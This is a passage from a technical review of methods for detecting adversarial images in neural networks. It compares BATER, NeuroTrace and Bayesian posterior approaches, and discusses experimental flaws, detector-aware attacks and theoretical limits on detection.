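Other detectors for ordinary networks use neither random weights nor altered images. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) tested six standard detectors, fitted only on natural images, on an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. On the last hidden layer, the best detector for each of 16 attacks had an average AUC of 0.918, an optimistic figure because the best detector was chosen afterwards. Five of the six detectors worked better on the last hidden layer alone than on all the hidden layers combined. The sixth, a one-class support vector machine, had an AUC of only 0.512 on the last layer.

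*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) kept more of the network's structure by building a graph for each image. Each node is a group of neurons, described by the average size of their values and how many are active. The edges carry the weights that connect the groups. A second neural network learned to classify these graphs as natural or attacked from 800 examples of each.

On a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, NeuroTrace had an AUC of 0.996 for PGD and caught 90.5% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate. When trained only on attacks that do not use the classifier's gradients, it had an AUC of 0.999 on PGD. But that test appears to have used only about 30 attacked images per attack, because every accuracy figure is a multiple of 1/60 and every detection rate is a multiple of 1/30. Building a graph took 16 to 21 seconds per image, and nobody tested NeuroTrace against an attack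 designed to evade it.

### How these results relate to BATER

The table lists results for PGD on CIFAR-10. Limits are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Network | PGD limit | Fitted on attacked images? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATER | Bayesian VGG16 | 0.03 in the journal version | Yes | 0.971 |
| Hidden-layer displacement | 14 ordinary networks | 0.031 | No | 0.888 |
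| Functional attribution | ResNet-18 with weight sampling | Not given | No, but saw all test images together | 0.982 |
| NeuroTrace | Ordinary ResNet-20 | Up to 0.3 | Yes | 0.996 |

These AUCs are not comparable enough to rank the detectors. Li and colleagues tuned BATER on PGD images, which gave it an advantage over displacement that is unrelated to random weights. NeuroTrace was also trained on PGD images, but the attacks in that study could change pixels ten times as much. Model mutation testing is even harder to compare because Wang and colleagues did not use PGD.

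These results help explain BATER's AUC of 0.538 on an ordinary VGG16. Kalita and Singh averaged 0.888 across 14 networks, including a VGG-16, with nearly the same PGD limit, so fixed weights are unlikely to leave too little evidence of an attack in the hidden layers. BATER's way of summarising those layers is a more plausible cause, especially since the detectors tested on AlexNet ranged from useful to no better than guessing on identical hidden values.

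None of these studies measured how far adding unfitted noise to the weights moves the hidden values. Applying LiBRe's variance score to Wang and colleagues' mutants would measure this. Comparing the results with those from a matched Bayesian network on the same attacked images would show how much the posterior adds.

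## More accurate posteriors and attackers who know the detector

A posterior may add little to detection because researchers have mostly used crude approximations of it. Smith and Gal, for example, attributed dropout's confident answers on meaningless images to a crude approximation. A network with the exact posterior might be uncertain about every adversarial input. Two theoretical results support this, but only under idealised conditions.

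### Conditions for having no adversarial inputs

The same two researchers proved the earlier result. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, consider a classifier with two classes and call a prediction confident if it gives one class a probability above, say, 0.9. Their idealised network meets two conditions:

- It classifies every training image correctly with probability 1, along with every variant that has the same label for the same reason, such as a photograph shifted sideways.
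- Its mutual information is above a fixed level everywhere except close to those images.

In the proof, each training image has a small region around it where the prediction stays confident and correct, because the network's output changes continuously. Outside these regions, the mutual information is above 0.325 nats, the entropy of the prediction (0.9, 0.1). The entropy of the average prediction is at least as large as the mutual information, so neither class can have a probability above 0.9 there. An attacker therefore can't produce a prediction that is both confident and wrong.

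Without the first condition, a network could pass by rejecting everything except its training images. Gal and Smith illustrate the condition with two classes, each a sphere, one inside the other. A network that ignores rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify all the other points.

The second condition assumes most of what the theorem concludes, and Gal and Smith acknowledge they haven't proved that such a network exists. They also note that other models can meet the conditions, including a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares images by their features. The theorem is therefore an argument for uncertainty that rises quickly away from the data, and a network could have this property without random weights.

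They tested the idea using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. The network's mutual information was higher for less probable images, as they had hoped. An attack that could change each pixel by 0.2 succeeded on 32% of images against this network, compared with 97% against an ordinary one.

However, random noise of the same size as the attack changed 23% of the Bayesian network's labels and only 3% of the ordinary network's. The Bayesian network's predictions had an average entropy of 0.59 under attack and 0.53 under noise, so a detector based on entropy would not have separated the two well. The attack also computed each gradient from a single draw of the weights, which may have made the Bayesian network look more robust than it was.

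### Gradients that cancel

The other theory concerns the gradient that an attacker follows. Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues proposed it in 2020 but could prove only part of it. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) proved the rest in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*.

Suppose every training point has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, but x₂ is always 0, and the correct output is x₁. The function f = x₁ + a·x₂ then fits the data perfectly for any value of a. An attacker can easily change the output of a network with a = 5 by altering x₂. But if the prior is symmetric around zero, a = −5 is just as probable after training. The two networks' outputs move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the average output stays the same. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are a real example, because they are always black.

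Bortolussi and colleagues prove that this cancellation happens in an infinitely wide network with the exact posterior, if the natural data fill a flat subspace. Real images don't fill one. A flat subspace contains the average of any two of its points, but the average of two digit images usually doesn't look like a digit. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately for data on a curved surface too, because a prediction often depends mainly on nearby training images.

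The theory also doesn't show that averaging requires drawing random weights at prediction time. For regression, the proof calculates the gradient of the posterior mean function, which has an explicit formula. A program could evaluate this formula once per input without drawing any weights, and the gradient would cancel in the same way.

Disagreement between draws does require a distribution, and here the theory is more encouraging for detection. Bortolussi and colleagues stress that the gradient vanishes only on average and still varies between draws. In the example, if *a* has a standard deviation of 4, moving x₂ from 0 to 0.5 leaves the average output unchanged but raises the standard deviation across draws from 0 to 2. A detector that measured this spread would detect the change. This fits the idea that altered images depend on weights that training left uncertain, although the theorem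 covers only the network's output, not its hidden layers.

### The experiments behind the theory

Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues also reported that Bayesian networks kept almost all of their accuracy on MNIST under attack. Feng and colleagues found errors in the published code and repeated the experiments, allowing attacks to change each pixel by at most 0.3. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Variational" means that each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution.

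| Posterior | Natural images, rerun | FGSM, reported | FGSM, rerun | PGD, reported | PGD, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 95.89 | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational | 97.35 | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

Both networks had slightly higher reported accuracy under PGD than under FGSM, which was already a warning sign because PGD takes many steps and should do more damage.

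The original attack averaged the gradients of separate draws instead of attacking the average prediction. It also applied the softmax twice, as in the experiment on cats and dogs, and the networks produced such large logits that many gradients became zero for numerical reasons. The attacks had therefore failed because of the software, not because opposite gradients cancelled.

Feng and colleagues accept the theory in its infinite limit and dispute only the experiments, because they doubt that the theory explains how the finite networks behave. They also retested a Bayesian defence by Zhang and colleagues, who had attacked it using a single draw of the network's weights. In the retest, the defence's accuracy under PGD fell from 11.4% to 4.2% on MNIST with a pixel limit of 0.16.

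### How a weak attack distorts a comparison of detectors

These errors affected classification accuracy, but a weak attack can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacked images that have barely crossed into the wrong class and 30% of those far inside it. An attack that works well on an ordinary network might leave 10% of its images near the boundary. The same attack might work less well with a random network's gradients and leave 80% there. The detector would then catch 36% of the attacks on the ordinary network and 78% of those on the random one, even though its detection rate for each kind of image is the same on both networks.

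Leaving out failed attacks doesn't solve this problem, because it keeps the images that the attacker only just pushed across the boundary. The bias can also go the other way, since BATER found high-confidence C&W attacks on CIFAR-10 easier to detect than weaker ones.

This doubt applies to BATER's comparison of two networks. Li and colleagues used several passes for each gradient, but their description doesn't make clear whether they attacked the average prediction or averaged the gradients of separate draws, which is a weaker method. The comparison would be easier to judge if they had reported how often the attacks succeeded on each network and how confident the wrong predictions were.

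### A benchmark for output uncertainty

Feng and colleagues also tested detection with four kinds of posterior: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout, independent Gaussians, and function-space variational inference, which fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of its weights. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Half of the test inputs were natural and half attacked, and the detector rejected the inputs with the highest entropy first.

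Their measure is the average selective accuracy, which is the classifier's accuracy on the inputs the detector doesn't reject, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. For a classifier that gets every natural image right and every attacked one wrong, Feng and colleagues put the score of a perfect detector at 87.5%, a random one at 50% and the worst possible one at 12.5%.

The two extremes are slightly off because they are based on accuracy changing in a straight line. After a perfect detector rejects a fraction r of the inputs, accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r), until all the attacked inputs are gone. The average of this curve is about 84.7%, and the corresponding figure for the worst detector is 15.3%.

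The table gives the results. PGD+ is an attack that also tries to lower the network's uncertainty.

| Dataset | Posterior | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | Dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | Independent Gaussians | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST | Function-space | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
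| Fashion-MNIST | Dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Independent Gaussians | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Function-space | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Independent Gaussians | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The FGSM scores overstate detection because the networks still classified many of those images correctly. For example, the function-space network on MNIST got 42% of them right. PGD reduced the MNIST networks' accuracy to below 1%, so their PGD scores mostly reflect detection.

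Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did best on both datasets where Feng and colleagues could use it. Its score of about 60% on MNIST is the benchmark's strongest evidence that better posteriors might help, but that is still far from perfect detection, and on Fashion-MNIST it did slightly worse than guessing. The CIFAR-10 network was too large for this method, so its performance there is unknown.

Part of the lead could also come from the attack, which used ten weight draws per step, while the final prediction averaged 100. Ten draws may represent a narrow Gaussian well but miss much of the variety that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo finds. Feng and colleagues considered ten enough because the attack already broke every network's accuracy, but more draws might still have lowered the detection scores further. Their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo sample was also small, with 100 draws after a warm-up of 100, so it may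 not have covered the true posterior well.

The quality of the other posteriors made little difference. Feng and colleagues describe function-space inference as the state of the art, but it had the lowest score on MNIST under PGD+. On CIFAR-10, the three methods scored within half a point of each other under the same attack.

The benchmark can't show whether random weights help or hurt, because none of its detection tests includes an ordinary network. The comparison would have been easy, since an ordinary network's predictions also have an entropy. Feng and colleagues did include an ordinary network when they measured accuracy. Under PGD, the ordinary version of the smaller network scored 1.1% on MNIST and 8.0% on Fashion-MNIST, slightly more than any of its Bayesian counterparts. The appendix also shows no clear advantage for the Bayesian networks under weaker attacks.

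It doesn't test hidden layers either. The LiBRe experiments showed that hidden values can reveal an attack when the class probabilities don't, so failure to detect attacks from the output is weak evidence that BATER would fail.

### BATER against an attacker who knows about it

Li and colleagues tested two attacks that took BATER into account. The one in the preprint used their observation that PGD widens the spread of hidden values. It limited the spread of the final scores, which also narrowed the spread in nearby layers. In this test, BATER used only the last several layers because the attack might not affect earlier ones.

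| Dataset | AUC, ordinary PGD | AUC, restricted PGD | Caught at 1% false positives, ordinary PGD | Caught at 1% false positives, restricted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.893 | 81.3% | 0.2% |
| MNIST | 0.989 | 0.945 | 73.3% | 51.9% |
| ImageNet-sub | 0.976 | 0.915 | 72.9% | 22.1% |

Li and colleagues describe the performance on CIFAR-10 as "not bad", which is fair for the AUC but not for the detection rate. At a threshold that flags 1% of natural photographs, BATER flagged only 0.2% of attacked ones, so it was five times as likely to flag an untouched photograph. Even at a 10% false positive rate, it missed 39% of the attacks.

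In the journal version, Li and colleagues attacked BATER's detection score directly. They had ruled this out in the preprint because the score is hard to differentiate, but they later found a close approximation to its gradient. They tested the attack on 1,000 images from each dataset. On MNIST, the AUC fell to 0.644 and the classifier labelled 20.3% of the attacked images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.801 and the accuracy was 11.2%. Results on ImageNet-sub were similar to those on MNIST.

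The two goals evidently conflict somewhat, since the MNIST classifier got one in five attacked images right. Li and colleagues consider BATER's combined accuracy and detection performance acceptable. However, a detector with these AUCs would be of little use where attacks are rare. If the scores for clean and attacked images were normally distributed with equal spread, detectors with AUCs of 0.801 and 0.644 would catch about 13% and 4% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

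Li and colleagues gave the two goals equal weight, but a real attacker could try many weightings and keep the best, which might work better still. LiBRe's AUC usually fell much further under its own detector-aware attack, but the attacks were different, so this doesn't show that BATER is more robust.

Neither test included BATER on an ordinary network. This is a serious omission because Li and colleagues argue that detectors without randomness are easier to break, as they rely on a single pass. MNIST would be the natural place to test this, since BATER worked fairly well there on an ordinary network in the gray-box setting. If a detector-aware attack pushed that network's AUC well below 0.644, the random weights would probably be making evasion harder. But they might make little difference, because BATER pools many values from several passes, so its score may vary little between draws, and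 an attacker can aim at the average score without knowing which weights the defender will draw.

### Attacks on uncertainty

An attacker can also target uncertainty without trying to change a label. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* showed that small changes could make a network uncertain about ordinary digits. It also tested an attack that altered images of the letters A to J to make a network trained on digits confident about them.

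Lowering the uncertainty of letters was harder than raising the uncertainty of digits. Still, a change with a Euclidean length of 0.5 nearly erased the difference in entropy between the two groups. The network was tiny, with two hidden layers of ten neurons, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger networks.

Feng and colleagues had found the same weakness in larger networks. They altered pictures of clothes to lower the uncertainty of networks trained on MNIST. Average selective accuracy fell from about 84% to 47% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and to between 15% and 20% with the other posteriors. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, accuracy on the same measure fell from around 80% to 15%, the worst possible result. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo again resisted the attack better than the approximations, but not well enough to be useful.

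Secrecy may not help much either. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* reports that, in a test on wine quality data, an attacker who didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as one who knew everything. An attacker with only a third of the training data did worse but still changed the prediction a lot. The network was a small regression model, so this is only weak evidence against the LiBRe team's advice to keep an image detector secret.

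### Modelling the attacker during training

The team behind these attacks later proposed a defence. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, include the attacker in the probabilistic model. During training, they assume that the network sees a hidden, attacked version x′ of each image x, so the probability of the correct label y becomes

p(y | x, w) = average of p(y | x′, w) over possible attacks.

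Bayes' rule then gives a posterior that accounts for these attacks. Feng and colleagues had criticised earlier Bayesian defences for replacing the training images with attacked versions, because the result no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. Arce and colleagues avoid this objection by changing the model.

Training still requires an approximation, because the exact objective contains the logarithm of the average above, which is hard to optimise. They use the average of the logarithms instead. If two attacked versions give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct label, the logarithm of the average is −0.69 and the average of the logarithms is −1.20. The approximation therefore penalises a network more for getting one version badly wrong.

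They also describe a defence that is applied after training. It treats the input as a possibly altered copy of an unknown natural image and averages the network's predictions for the training images that could have produced it. The table gives accuracy on MNIST when attacks could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 2.

| Defence | Natural images | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% |
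| Standard adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
| Attacker modelled in training, one-step attacks | 96% | 67% |
| Attacker modelled in training, mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Attacker modelled in training, attacks from a second network | 96% | 60% |
| Attacker modelled after training, fixed posterior | 87% | 77% |
| Attacker modelled after training, posterior updated for each input | 89% | 81% |

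The versions applied during training kept their accuracy on natural images and resisted PGD far better than the undefended network. The versions applied after training resisted it best, but they lost accuracy on natural images and need the whole training set to classify each input.

The comparison with standard adversarial training is less convincing because Arce and colleagues trained the comparison network only on one-step attacks. Training on multi-step attacks, as Mądry and colleagues did when they popularised the method, would have made a stronger baseline.

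Arce and colleagues did not test a hidden-layer detector, and their training could make detection either harder or easier. A network that classifies attacked images correctly might also process them more like natural images, leaving smaller differences for a detector such as BATER to pick up. But attackers would also need to change the images more to cause a mistake, and larger changes might be easier to detect. Testing BATER on one of these networks would show which effect is stronger.

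### From a detector to a robust classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) as Hard as Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022), which Feng and colleagues cite, proves that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier. This is another reason to be cautious about strong claims for any detector.

Suppose a classifier and a detector together handle every change up to a size ε. Natural images pass the detector and get the correct label, and any altered image either sets off the alarm or also gets the correct label. Now take an image that someone has altered by at most ε/2:

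1. Search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that passes the detector. The search always succeeds, because the original natural image is among them.
2. Return the label of the image found. It is within ε/2 of the altered image and therefore within ε of the original, so its label must be correct.

A detector that worked against every attack with a limit of 8/255 would therefore give us a classifier that resists every attack with a limit of 4/255. Researchers have tried to build robust classifiers for about a decade, and Feng and colleagues write that only adversarial training has held up in experiments at the usual attack strengths. They conclude that claims about detection should be tested equally strictly.

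The classifier in this proof would be impractical because it would have to search an enormous number of images. A fast detector could therefore exist even if nobody can build an equally fast robust classifier. The result also applies only to detectors that withstand every attack within the limit. BATER's gray-box results don't amount to a claim that it can do this, and it falls well short against attackers who know the detector.
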